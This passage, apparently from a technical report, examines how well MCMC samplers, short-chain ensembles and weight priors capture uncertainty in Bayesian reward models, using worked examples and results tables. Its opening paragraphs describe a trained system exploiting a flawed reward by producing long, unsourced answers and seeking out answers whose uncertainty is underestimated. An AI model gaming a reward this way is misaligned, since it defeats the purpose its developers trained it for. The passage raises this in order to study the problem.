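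In the sourcing and length example, R-hat can fail to detect that some chains have settled on the sourcing reward and others on the length reward. If the better-sourced answer is also the longer one in every held-out comparison, the chains predict the comparisons equally well, and R-hat for each prediction is close to 1. The chains disagree only when a short, well-sourced answer is compared with a long, unsourced one. The test set contains no such pair, but a system trained to maximise length will soon produce long, unsourced answers.

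Suppose the posterior has two modes, one that rewards length and one that rewards sourcing, and developers penalise uncertainty by ranking answers on the average reward minus twice its standard deviation. A safe answer with an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.8. A long, unsourced answer has an average reward of 2 in the length mode and −2 in the sourcing mode, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. If half the draws come from each mode, its overall average is 0 and its standard deviation is about 2, so it scores about −4. If all the draws come from the length mode, it scores 1.4 and ranks above the safe answer. Optimisation makes this error more likely to matter, because a system that searches many answers for the highest adjusted score will tend to find those whose uncertainty is underestimated.

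Neither study tested reward models, and their figures for image distortions do not apply to text or robot trajectories. But 60 million passes through the data did not produce chains that agree on blurred photographs, so a much shorter run on a reward network needs its own evidence that it covers the answers a trained system will produce.

### Many short chains from trained networks

Few researchers have tried to repeat a run of that size. Recent work instead starts many short chains from networks that ordinary training has already fitted. The procedure has four steps:

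1. Train several networks from different random starting points, as for a deep ensemble.
2. Start one chain from each trained network.
3. Run each chain for a limited time and save its draws.
4. Pool all the draws, usually giving each one equal weight.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) used 12 chains for most of its experiments and 4 to 10 for its larger networks. Its sampler moves at constant energy, which lets it explore the posterior faster than standard HMC. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapted that sampler to larger networks by computing each step from part of the data.

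Sommer and Rügamer base much of their case for sampling on ensembles of this kind. They collected results from several papers, which compare sampling with methods that only train:

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Training only | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 11.2 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
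| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette images | 22 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 images | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (higher is better) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
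| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Their claim that sampling takes about as much computation as training applies once each chain has a good starting point. With older methods and software, sampling took 10 or 100 times more computation. They also compared methods on a small regression problem, predicting noise from an aircraft wing section with a network of three hidden layers of 16 units. A single chain with 1,000 draws predicted as well as 35 separately trained networks and took less time. However, each prediction requires running the network once per draw, which they estimate can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as a prediction from a single network. That is a serious obstacle for a reward model that has to score millions of answers during training.

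Sampling has needed less computation since 2021 partly because samplers and software have improved, and partly because the task has changed. Izmailov and colleagues used trajectories long enough to cross a large part of the posterior, and discarded the early draws to reduce the influence of the starting point. A short chain that starts from a trained network mainly samples the region around that network. Sommer and Rügamer accept this, and describe their goal as a better and more trustworthy approximation, not "asymptotic perfection".

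The table supports their claim that sampling can improve predictions at this scale, though the comparisons vary in strength. The two networks with 11 and 22 million weights were compared with deep ensembles, a demanding baseline. The wide network was compared with a method that averages weights along a training run, and the language model was compared with ordinary training. The language-model result is the most relevant to reward modelling because it measures whether uncertainty identifies unfamiliar inputs, and the improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 is large. The same model did slightly worse on English text.

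In the language model, sampling covered less than 3% of the weights and left the rest at fixed values, which defines a different posterior with no uncertainty in the fixed weights. Fixing weights need not harm predictions. Sharma and colleagues ran HMC on growing subsets of a small network's weights and found that predictions first improved and then levelled off as they sampled more weights. When they tested on a range of inputs missing from the training data, sampling more weights eventually made predictions worse. But they point out that partly sampled networks do not approximate the full network's posterior predictions, so a good score for a partly sampled network is not evidence about the full one.

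### What a predictive score cannot show about mode weights

Suppose the posterior has several modes that represent different functions. Let w_k be the probability of mode k and E_k[h] the average of h within it. The correct posterior average is

E[h] = w₁E₁[h] + w₂E₂[h] + …

If the chains are equally long and never leave the modes where they start, the pooled draws estimate

q₁E₁[h] + q₂E₂[h] + …,

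where q_k is the share of chains that started in mode k. As the number of chains grows, q_k converges to the probability that training ends in mode k. This depends on the random initial weights, the optimiser and the length of training. Nothing makes it equal to w_k, so adding chains does not remove the error.

How often training ends in a mode can differ enormously from the mode's posterior probability, which depends on its volume as well as its height. Suppose two modes have the same shape and peak density, but one is 1% wider in each of 4,096 directions, the number of connections between two layers of 64 units. Its volume is 1.01⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, times as large, so it holds practically all the probability. Training might still end in the narrower mode half of the time. An ensemble can also miss a mode that holds most of the posterior. If training ends in that mode only 2% of the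 time, an ensemble of 12 chains will miss it 78% of the time.

Held-out predictions do not reveal errors of this sort when the modes predict the held-out data equally well. In the example of sourcing and length, a pool with half of its draws in each mode gets the same score as a pool with 99% in one of them. More generally, Izmailov and colleagues point out that a method can do well on benchmarks without accurately approximating the posterior's predictions. In their tests on distorted images, a deep ensemble of 50 networks was more accurate than HMC (77% against 71%), although it was further from the reference posterior. The ensemble's predictions matched those of HMC on only 79% of the images, while separate HMC chains matched each other on 86%.

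Samplers that work differently can also get similar scores. On ResNet-18, Sommer and colleagues' sampler reached a log predictive density of −0.2598, and an older sampler that repeatedly enlarges and shrinks its steps reached −0.2584. Both beat the deep ensemble's −0.3026. These results are good evidence that exploring around trained networks improves predictions, but they do not show which sampler, if either, reproduces the posterior. The samplers used on the networks with 11, 22 and 73 million weights raise a further doubt, because they compute each step from part of the data and accept moves without the Metropolis–Hastings test. *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024) reports the 73-million-weight result.

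Isolated modes may be less common than the theory suggests, which is the best defence of these ensembles. If the connected regions that Izmailov and colleagues describe are typical, a chain can leave a poor starting point and drift towards wider regions, which would correct the weight given to each mode. Sommer and colleagues also report that their sampler crossed barriers and found several modes in artificial mixtures of normal distributions. Neither result shows that short chains on a large network have time to do this. Short chains do add the uncertainty around each trained network, which a deep ensemble leaves out, and this helps reward models even when the weights between modes are wrong.

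### Looking at the pattern of disagreement

The convergence graph of Gu and colleagues shows which chains disagree, which a single R-hat for all chains does not. Each point in the graph is a chain, and two points are connected if the R-hat for that pair is below a threshold, 1.05 by default. If all the points form one connected group, the chains agree. Several groups suggest that the chains have settled in different modes. A point with no connections is either the only chain in its mode or a chain that has failed to mix.

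In a test with two equally probable modes, eight chains split into groups of five and three. The graph recovered both modes, but the pooled draws gave one of them 62.5% of the probability instead of 50%. Gu and colleagues warn against treating the size of a group as the probability of its mode. They suggest combining the groups by stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best predictions. These weights do not estimate posterior probabilities, and if the groups predict the available data equally well, as the sourcing and length rewards do, predictive performance does not favor any particular weights.

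The method needs at least twice as many chains as modes to confirm every mode with at least two chains. In weight space, a layer of 64 units would require more than 10⁸⁹ chains. If chains are compared by reward gaps instead, the copies coincide and the number of distinct groups may be manageable. The graph then depends on which gaps the user chooses, and it shows sourcing and length as separate groups only if the pairs include answers that the two groups rank differently.

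Sommer and Rügamer consider weight-space diagnostics uninformative for neural networks because of the copies, and warn that function-space diagnostics can make chains look more alike than they are. They consider finding a better way to assess convergence an open problem.

### A recent test on small networks

In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) tested convergence directly on networks small enough for long runs. Their samplers move the weights along simple paths and change direction at random times. In the "sticky" versions, a weight that reaches zero stays there for a random period, so the posterior can give some probability to a weight being exactly zero. The test used two sizes of network, with 752 and 5,852 parameters, to predict Boston house prices. They trained four networks of each size, which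 ended in different modes, and started a chain from each, allowing each chain ten million gradient evaluations.

Arnstad and colleagues monitored the model's estimate of the data noise and its error on test data. On the smaller network, all the samplers converged by these measures, with R-hat at most 1.01, and only one sticky version at its sparsest setting had an effective sample size below 400. On the larger network, a well-known form of HMC also converged. The ZigZag sampler, whose paths are straight lines, reached the same noise estimate and test error from all four starting points, with R-hat up to 1.04. But its effective sample size was only 70 to 170, which corresponds to a Monte Carlo error of 8% to 12% of the posterior standard deviation. They write that they "do not claim full convergence" for it.

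The Boomerang sampler did not converge on the larger network. It moves along curves around a normal distribution centred on the trained network. When that network fits its training data too closely, it underestimates the noise, so the normal distribution is too narrow and the chain stays in small loops around its starting point. In a separate comparison on the same network, with a tenth of that budget and five splits of the data, the standard Boomerang had a typical prediction error of 2.75, almost the same as HMC's 2.73. Prediction error alone would therefore not have revealed that Boomerang's 90% prediction intervals contained only 82% of the true prices, compared with 89% for HMC.

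These results are encouraging for HMC on networks of a few thousand weights, since chains that began in different modes came to agree on both measures. But test error is averaged over many houses, so two functions can have the same test error and still give very different predictions for a particular house. For a reward model, the corresponding check would be R-hat on individual reward gaps, including those between the unusual answers a system produces after training against the reward.

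## Minibatch samplers and the distribution they actually sample

The convergence theorem applies only if the posterior is the chain's stationary distribution. Metropolis–Hastings and HMC ensure this with an acceptance step that uses the whole dataset. Most samplers for networks with millions of weights skip that step and compute each move from a minibatch, a small random part of the data. These samplers can settle into a stationary distribution, but it generally differs from the posterior, and its width depends on the step size and batch size.

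### Why an exact step needs the whole dataset

Let U(θ) be minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so that U is low where the posterior density is high:

U(θ) = −log p(θ) − Σ log σ(β(r_θ(A_i) − r_θ(B_i))).

With a symmetric proposal, Metropolis–Hastings accepts a move from θ to θ′ with probability min(1, exp(−Δ)), where Δ = U(θ′) − U(θ). U is a sum with one term for every comparison, so the program must score both answers in every pair to decide on each move. With 100,000 comparisons, a run of 10,000 steps requires two billion scores. HMC also needs the gradient of U at every step along each trajectory. *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics* (Sekkat and Stoltz, 2023) describes this computation, which grows in proportion to the amount of data, as the usual bottleneck.

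Ordinary training avoids computing the gradient over the full dataset by estimating it from a minibatch. The estimate is right on average, which is enough for finding a good set of weights. But in a sampler, errors in the gradient add to the chain's random movement, which determines the reported uncertainty.

### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced the best-known minibatch sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in 2011. One step is

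θ′ = θ − (ε/2)(∇U(θ) + ζ) + √ε η.

Here ε is the step size, ∇U is the gradient over the full dataset, ζ is the error from using a minibatch, and η is fresh standard normal noise for each weight. The program computes only the sum ∇U + ζ, so it cannot separate the two. The gradient moves the chain towards weights that fit the data, and the injected noise η keeps it from settling at the posterior's peak.

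If the gradient noise ζ were zero and the step size ε infinitesimal, these two effects would balance and the chain would sample the posterior. A finite step uses the slope at its starting point for the whole move, and SGLD has no acceptance step to correct the resulting error. The gradient noise also spreads the chain out further than the injected noise alone would.

If the gradient noise has variance G, it adds ε²G/4 to the variance of each step, while the injected noise adds ε. The ratio of the first to the second is εG/4, so the gradient noise becomes negligible as ε goes to zero. But the gradient term in each step is also proportional to ε, so the chain stops moving in that limit.

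### One weight and 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a reward model has a single weight θ, which multiplies one feature. The data are 10,000 comparisons between answers that differ by 0.2 on this feature, and people choose each option about half of the time. β is 1 and the prior is flat. Each comparison adds 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01 to the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance). The total precision is Λ = 100, and the posterior is close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

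The gradient from one comparison also has a variance of 0.01. The program uses a minibatch of 100 comparisons to estimate the summed gradient over all 10,000, so it multiplies the minibatch's summed gradient by 100. This gives G = 100² × 100 × 0.01 = 10,000.

For this posterior ∇U = Λθ, and the update becomes θ′ = (1 − εΛ/2)θ − (ε/2)ζ + √ε η. Once the chain has settled, θ′ has the same variance V as θ:

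V = (1 − εΛ/2)²V + ε²G/4 + ε, which gives V = (1 + εG/4) / (Λ(1 − εΛ/4)).

The correct variance is 1/Λ. The last two columns below use the autocorrelation time to measure what one independent draw takes.

| Step size ε | Comparisons per step | Variance, relative to the correct one | Steps per independent draw | Passes through the data per independent draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 10,000 | 1.11 | 9 | 9 |
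| 0.004 | 100 | 12.2 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.00004 | 100 | 1.10 | 999 | 10 |
| 0.000004 | 100 | 1.01 | 9,999 | 100 |

With ε = 0.004 and minibatches of 100, the variance is about 12 times too large, and the 95% credible interval is ±0.69 instead of ±0.20. Gradient noise causes nearly all of the error, since the same step size with the full dataset inflates the variance by only 11%. Doubling the batch size to 200 would reduce the factor from 12.2 to 6.7. When developers choose the batch size to fit their hardware, as they often do, the reported uncertainty about human preferences would depend on their available memory.

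With ε = 0.00004 the variance is only 10% too large, but the chain moves so slowly that its correlation with an earlier position takes about 500 steps to fall to 37%. The autocorrelation time is 999 steps, so one independent draw takes ten passes through the data, about as many as the full-data version needs for similar accuracy. Limiting the excess variance to a fraction δ of the correct variance takes about 1/δ passes per independent draw, whatever the batch size. Minibatches still save memory and let a chain leave a poor starting point quickly, but here they do not reduce the computation needed for accurate draws.

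Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the same kind of error for many weights at once. Near a mode where the posterior is roughly normal, SGLD with a constant step size overestimates the posterior's spread. They also argue that no method that uses only minibatch gradients can produce more than about one independent draw per pass through the data, even if the posterior is normal and the model is correct.

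The inflation varies across weights. Suppose the model has a second weight whose feature differs by only 0.02 between answers and varies independently of the first weight's feature. The data constrain this weight much less, so its posterior standard deviation is 1, ten times that of the first. At ε = 0.004, its sampled variance is only 10% too large, while the first weight's is 12 times too large. The second weight therefore appears three times as uncertain as the first in the samples, when it is ten times as uncertain under the posterior. A program that chooses questions where the reward is most uncertain would use this incorrect comparison.

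### Letting the step size shrink

SGLD can be asymptotically exact if the step size decreases during the run. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conditions, which are that the step sizes tend to zero, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite. The infinite sum lets the chain still travel any distance, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated error.

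In their experiments, the step size at step t is the initial one multiplied by (1 + t)^−0.55, which meets these conditions. On this schedule, a million steps simulate only as much movement as about 1,100 steps of the initial size. Sekkat and Stoltz consider decreasing steps impractical, especially for posteriors with several modes, because the chain already crosses between modes slowly at a constant step size. Practical runs often keep the step size constant or stop while it is still well above zero, and either way some of the bias remains.

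### An acceptance test on a minibatch

Restoring the acceptance step does not solve the problem if Δ is computed from a minibatch. The estimate of Δ is right on average, but the acceptance probability is a nonlinear function of Δ, so errors in the estimate do not average out in the acceptance probability.

In the one-weight example, a proposed move from θ = 0.1 to θ = 0.2 has a true Δ of 1.5, so it should be accepted with probability 0.22. With minibatches of 100, the estimate of Δ has a standard deviation of 10. If its error is normal, the average acceptance probability is 0.48 for this move and 0.60 for the reverse move, which should always be accepted. The ratio of these two averages determines how often the chain visits 0.2 relative to 0.1, so it visits 0.2 about 80% as often when the correct figure is 22%. The chain therefore samples a much flatter distribution than the posterior.

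In *Mini-Batch Metropolis-Hastings MCMC with Reversible SGLD Proposal*, Wu, Wang and Wong (2019) designed a minibatch test for which they could work out the flatter distribution. The test replaces the log-likelihood of all n data points with a constant c times the average log-likelihood in the minibatch. The chain then samples approximately from the posterior at temperature T = n/c, which is flattened like the target distributions of the hot chains in parallel tempering.

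The approximation is good only if c is small. When the number of parameters is fixed, Wu and colleagues suggest setting c just below the square root of the batch size. For 10,000 comparisons in batches of 100, c is then below 10 and T is above 1,000, which makes the standard deviation in the example more than 30 times too large. Wu and colleagues want to find good network weights, so they prove that well-separated peaks stay approximately where they were. They state that they are not trying to sample the exact posterior.

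### Noise that differs between directions

Another approach omits the injected noise and relies on gradient noise alone. Mandt and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size samples an approximately normal distribution around a mode, and that its settings can be tuned to bring that distribution close to the posterior. In the one-weight example, ε = 0.0004 gives a variance only 1% too large and one independent draw per pass, which matches their limit. But the second weight would get the same variance, 0.01, when its correct variance is 1, so a single step size cannot be right for both weights.

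The sampler of Sommer and colleagues, discussed earlier for its results on image networks, also relies on gradient noise alone. It uses microcanonical dynamics, in which the chain moves at constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, noise of equal strength in every direction leaves the posterior stationary. If the noise is anisotropic, meaning stronger in some directions than in others, it turns the chain systematically, and any stationary distribution differs from the posterior. Minibatch noise is usually anisotropic, as it is for the two weights above. The theorem applies only to microcanonical dynamics, not to SGLD.

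Sommer and colleagues measured the effect on three ten-dimensional distributions whose averages they knew exactly: a normal distribution with very different widths in different directions, a curved "banana" and a funnel. They added artificial gradient noise and ran ten chains of a million draws for each case. The noise was equal in all directions, unequal along the axes, unequal along rotated axes, or unequal and dependent on position. The bias in the table is the squared error in the average of θ², divided by the variance of θ². SGHMC is a minibatch version of HMC with friction and no acceptance step.

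| Distribution | Noise | Microcanonical | SGLD | SGHMC | Microcanonical, preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Isotropic | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.006 |
| | Unequal | 0.245 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.038 |
| | Rotated | 0.502 | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.055 |
| | Position-dependent | 0.157 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.093 |
| Banana | Isotropic | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| | Unequal | 0.302 | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.046 |
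| | Rotated | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.070 |
| | Position-dependent | 0.048 | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.052 |
| Funnel | Isotropic | 0.014 | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.021 |
| | Unequal | 0.283 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| | Rotated | 0.453 | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.004 |
| | Position-dependent | 0.023 | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.012 |

For a single normally distributed parameter, a bias of 0.245 means the variance is wrong by about 70%, and a bias of 0.003 means it is wrong by about 8%. The basic microcanonical sampler has very little bias under isotropic noise, but it does worse than SGLD on all three distributions under the two constant kinds of anisotropic noise.

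The last column shows the effect of preconditioning, a fix proposed by Sommer and colleagues that rescales each parameter by a running estimate of its gradient noise. Preconditioning reduced the bias in eight of the nine anisotropic cases, and the preconditioned sampler had a lower bias than SGLD and SGHMC in all nine. The fix is partial because it treats each parameter separately, ignoring correlations in the noise, and omits a correction that position-dependent rescaling strictly requires. On the normal distribution with unequal noise, the preconditioned sampler still has a bias of 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for the same dynamics with exact gradients.

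They also compared the preconditioned minibatch sampler with a full-data sampler on small regression networks. When both took the same number of steps, the minibatch sampler's log predictive density on a building-energy dataset was 1.67, compared with 2.20 for the full-data sampler. It reached 2.02 when both made the same number of passes through the data. On two other datasets the gap almost disappeared. The minibatch sampler thus needed about as many passes as the full-data sampler to predict nearly as well, which is what the one-weight example would suggest.

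The sampler became unstable on larger networks, so Sommer and colleagues also reject any step whose numerical error is unusually large, typically the worst 2%. They describe this rule as a replacement for a Metropolis–Hastings test that takes little computation. It prevents the chain from diverging, but it doesn't make the posterior the chain's stationary distribution.

### Fixed moves and ordered minibatches

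The lattice sampler of Mensch and colleagues limits the damage that gradient noise can do. In the notation used here, every weight moves up or down by exactly √ε at each step, and the minibatch gradient affects only the probability of each direction:

P(up) = 1/2 − (√ε/4)(∇U + ζ).

The average move is the same as in SGLD. Since the size of the move is fixed, the noise can't lengthen it, and in the one-weight example the variance is exactly 1/Λ as long as the formula gives a valid probability. It almost always does at ε = 0.00004, where SGLD's variance is 10% too large. At ε = 0.004 the formula usually gives values below 0 or above 1. The program replaces these with 0 or 1, which weakens the average pull of the gradient and makes the variance about four times too large, compared with 12 times for SGLD.

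With several weights, gradient noise can still distort the correlations between them. Mensch and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sampler's error with three parts. Two are the same as for SGLD, and the part that comes from minibatch noise is never larger. They confirmed the advantage on a regression with 1,000 data points and 20 parameters, where they could compute the distance from the true posterior:

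| Batch size | Initial step size in their notation (ε/2) | SGLD | Lattice sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 19.9 | 6.06 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.483 | 0.202 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.838 | 0.165 |
| 64 | 0.0001 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.051 | 0.056 |

Exact draws would score about 0.055 because the number of samples is finite. The lattice sampler is clearly better with small batches and large steps, and the difference disappears when both samplers are accurate. The results were more mixed on a logistic regression, whose likelihood has the same form as Bradley–Terry's. With batches of 16 and an initial step size of 0.1, SGLD had an error of 0.50, compared with 0.94 for the lattice sampler. Like SGLD, the lattice sampler is asymptotically exact when the step size goes to zero.

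The order of the minibatches also matters. If a sampler draws each minibatch independently, halving the step size typically halves its bias. The sampler in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* goes through all the minibatches in a random order and then in the reverse order. Some of the errors cancel, so halving the step size divides the bias by about four. The proof requires U to curve upwards everywhere. This excludes posteriors with several modes, so the proof does not cover the network with 73 million weights in the same paper.

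A more accurate method of simulating the chain's path makes the bias shrink faster when gradients use the full data. With minibatches, the theory in *Revisiting the Effects of Stochasticity for Hamiltonian Samplers* (Franzese, Milios and colleagues, 2021) guarantees at best that the bias shrinks with the square of the step size, however accurate the method. In the paper's experiments, a third-order method reached that limit.

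Adaptive Langevin dynamics, which Sekkat and Stoltz study, adjusts the friction on the chain during the run to compensate for the noise that minibatches add. It removes the minibatch bias completely if the noise has the same covariance everywhere the chain goes. In their examples the covariance varied substantially, and the method reduced the bias but could not remove it.

### How far minibatch predictions are from HMC's

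The 2021 HMC run on CIFAR-10 provides a reference for checking these samplers on a realistic network. The same study trained the network with several minibatch samplers and measured how often each sampler's most probable class matched HMC's. It also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the sampler's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over the images. The first row of the table compares one HMC chain with the other two.

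| Method | Same class, ordinary images | Same class, distorted images | Distance, ordinary images | Distance, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 78.0% | 0.110 | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 79.0% | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step sizes | 92.7% | 80.9% | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.115 | 0.220 |

SGLD was about as far from HMC as a deep ensemble was, even though a deep ensemble isn't designed to sample the posterior. On ordinary images, SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC, the direction the Gaussian calculation predicts. But SGHMC with preconditioning and cyclical steps was slightly more confident than HMC, so minibatch samplers can be overconfident or underconfident relative to HMC.

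SGLD, like the deep ensemble, was more accurate than HMC on distorted images (79% versus 71%), although its predictions were further from those of the reference posterior.

These distances combine the effect of minibatches with the effects of each sampler's starting point, limited run time and partial coverage of the posterior.

### The case that step-size bias is secondary

Sommer and Rügamer argue that, for neural networks, researchers have paid too much attention to the missing acceptance step. In their view, if the step size is small enough, the errors from the starting point and from having too few draws usually outweigh the bias from finite steps. A strict acceptance test would remove that bias, but in a very high-dimensional space it would reject almost every move, so a run of realistic length would contain few distinct draws and have a large sampling error.

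The argument is convincing for short runs. With 20 effectively independent draws, an estimated variance has a random error of about 32%, so a bias of 10% hardly matters. With 200 draws the random error falls to 10%, and with more draws the bias exceeds it. The Gaussian formula also partly supports the argument, because it gives little minibatch bias for weights that the data barely constrain. Most weights in the 2021 run were of this kind, with a posterior spread close to their prior spread. But the bias is largest in the directions where the data are most informative, which include whatever the reward model has learned most reliably.

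Their claim depends on the step size being small enough. At ε = 0.004 the variance in the example is 12 times too large, and more draws would only estimate this wrong value more precisely. R-hat does not detect the error, because chains that share a step size and a batch size converge to the same wrong distribution. Sekkat and Stoltz find that minibatches contribute more to SGLD's bias than finite steps do, unless the batch contains nearly all the data. A step size that would be small enough with exact gradients can therefore be far too large with minibatches.

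If Sommer and Rügamer are right about which error to reduce first, minibatch samplers on large networks have a starting-point error even larger than their step-size bias. This is a further reason not to describe the samplers' draws as exact.

### Exact methods that use part of the data

Some samplers use only part of the data at each step and still have the exact posterior as their stationary distribution. *Data Subsampling for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kawasaki, Adu-Gyamfi and Holzmann, 2022) adapts one from statistical physics. If the minibatch estimate δ of Δ has normal error with known variance s², the sampler accepts a move with probability min(1, exp(−δ − s²/2)). The s²/2 term makes the ratio of forward to backward acceptance correct on average.

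However, acceptance falls exponentially as s² grows. For the move from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, s is 10, and the program would accept about one such proposal in four million, so it has to make much smaller moves. With moves of about 0.024, it accepts 23% of proposals and needs roughly 300 steps, or three passes through the data, for each independent draw. In a neural network the variance is also unknown, so the program must estimate it from several minibatches, and the method is then no longer strictly exact.

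For networks, Kawasaki and colleagues prefer a different target, the posterior that a dataset the size of one minibatch would give on average. They use the batch size to adjust how confident the predictions are. In the one-weight example with batches of 100, this target's standard deviation would be ten times that of the full posterior.

Pseudo-marginal methods need an unbiased, nonnegative estimate of the likelihood itself, and Wu and colleagues note that constructing one can require a carefully chosen lower bound on the likelihood. Adaptive tests enlarge the minibatch until their decision matches that of the full-data test with a chosen probability. They are still approximate, and close decisions can require most of the dataset.

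Piecewise deterministic samplers have no acceptance step. In the ZigZag sampler, which Arnstad and colleagues tested with full-data gradients, a weight reverses direction more often when U is rising steeply. The posterior is stationary only if the reversal rate in one direction minus the rate in the other equals the slope of U. Averaging over randomly chosen comparisons preserves this difference, so the program can use one comparison at each possible reversal and still sample the exact posterior.

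The noise makes the chain turn back more often. In the one-weight example at unit speed, ZigZag reverses about 4 times per unit of time with the full data and about 500 times with single comparisons. With single comparisons, it travels only a fiftieth of a posterior standard deviation between reversals, and one independent draw takes about four passes through the data. The sampler also needs an upper limit on the reversal rate to generate the possible reversal times. For a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a limit directly. For a deep network, a reliable limit is hard to find. The sampler is inexact if the limit is too low and wastes most of its computation if the limit is too high.

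Control variates can reduce the computation required. The sampler computes the full gradient once at a reference point, usually a mode, and uses minibatches only to estimate how the gradient differs at the chain's current position. This removes most of the minibatch noise near the reference point. The limit of one independent draw per pass doesn't apply here because it covers only methods that use minibatch gradients alone. Control variates work best on a posterior with one narrow mode. On a network's posterior, the chain can move far from the reference point, where the correction may no longer reduce the noise. The sampler then needs another full pass through the data to compute the gradient at a new reference point.

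## The prior over weights and what it implies about rewards

From here on, we assume the sampler is perfect, meaning its draws are independent and come from the exact posterior. Any fault in the reported uncertainty must then come from the prior or the likelihood. The usual prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0. This prior is easy to code, but its effect on rewards is hard to see from the weights.

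### From weights to reward functions

Each random draw of the weights produces one reward function, so the prior on weights is also a prior on reward functions. It determines which rewards count as plausible before anyone has answered a question.

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. If the network has two hidden layers of 64 units, no biases, and an N(0, 1) prior on every weight, each hidden layer multiplies the variance of the signal by 32. The score of an input vector of length 1 then has a standard deviation of 32. An input of all zeros always scores 0, so a reward gap of 32 between these two inputs is ordinary under this prior. With that gap and β = 1, Bradley–Terry implies that people pick the lower-scoring input about once in 80 trillion choices. Doubling the width to 128 units per layer doubles the standard deviation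 to 64.

Developers usually prevent this by dividing the prior variance by the width of the layer. In the example, doing so for the second and third sets of weights reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 at any width. At a gap of 0.5, people pick the better option 62% of the time, so the convention changes the choices expected under the prior from nearly certain to close to random. Neither the scaled nor the unscaled prior is based on evidence about human preferences.

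*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) explains that such priors are standard because it is hard to state beliefs about thousands of interacting weights. Most people therefore choose the simplest distribution, which is easy to sample and has a reputation for being uninformative. Sharma and colleagues write that these priors are "chosen for convenience" rather than because they capture anyone's beliefs about the data.

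### Rewards without a natural size

Comparisons leave an additive constant in the rewards undetermined. Statisticians who rank items with Bradley–Terry fix this constant by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). In a reward network, the constant is the bias of the output unit. This bias never affects the likelihood, so its posterior equals its prior after any number of comparisons.

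The bias cancels out of the gap between two rewards but still adds to the uncertainty of each raw score. Suppose the scores of two answers have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 without the bias. If each score is penalized by twice its standard deviation, the penalties differ by 0.8. Adding a bias with the prior N(0, 1) raises the standard deviations to 1.005 and 1.118, so the penalties differ by only 0.23.

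If some reward function agrees with every observed choice, doubling all its values makes each of those choices more probable. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the rewards grow. With a flat prior, the integral of prior times likelihood is then infinite, so no posterior exists.

Metropolis–Hastings gives no error message in this case, because it only uses density ratios. Far from zero, almost every ratio is close to 1, so the chain becomes a random walk. With steps of about 1, it is typically around 100 from the origin after 10,000 steps and around 200 after 40,000. The reported uncertainty would then depend on how long the program ran.

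A proper prior, one with a finite integral, guarantees that a posterior exists, but the size of the rewards then has to come from the prior. The table shows the posterior mean reward gap between two answers, A and B, with β = 1 and a normal prior on the gap.

| Prior standard deviation | 5 of 5 people prefer A | 50 of 50 prefer A | 45 of 50 prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
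| 10 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Flat prior | No posterior | No posterior | 2.3 |

Five dissenting answers put an upper limit on the gap, so the choice of prior matters little. When everyone agrees, the estimated gap grows with the prior's standard deviation, even with 50 answers.

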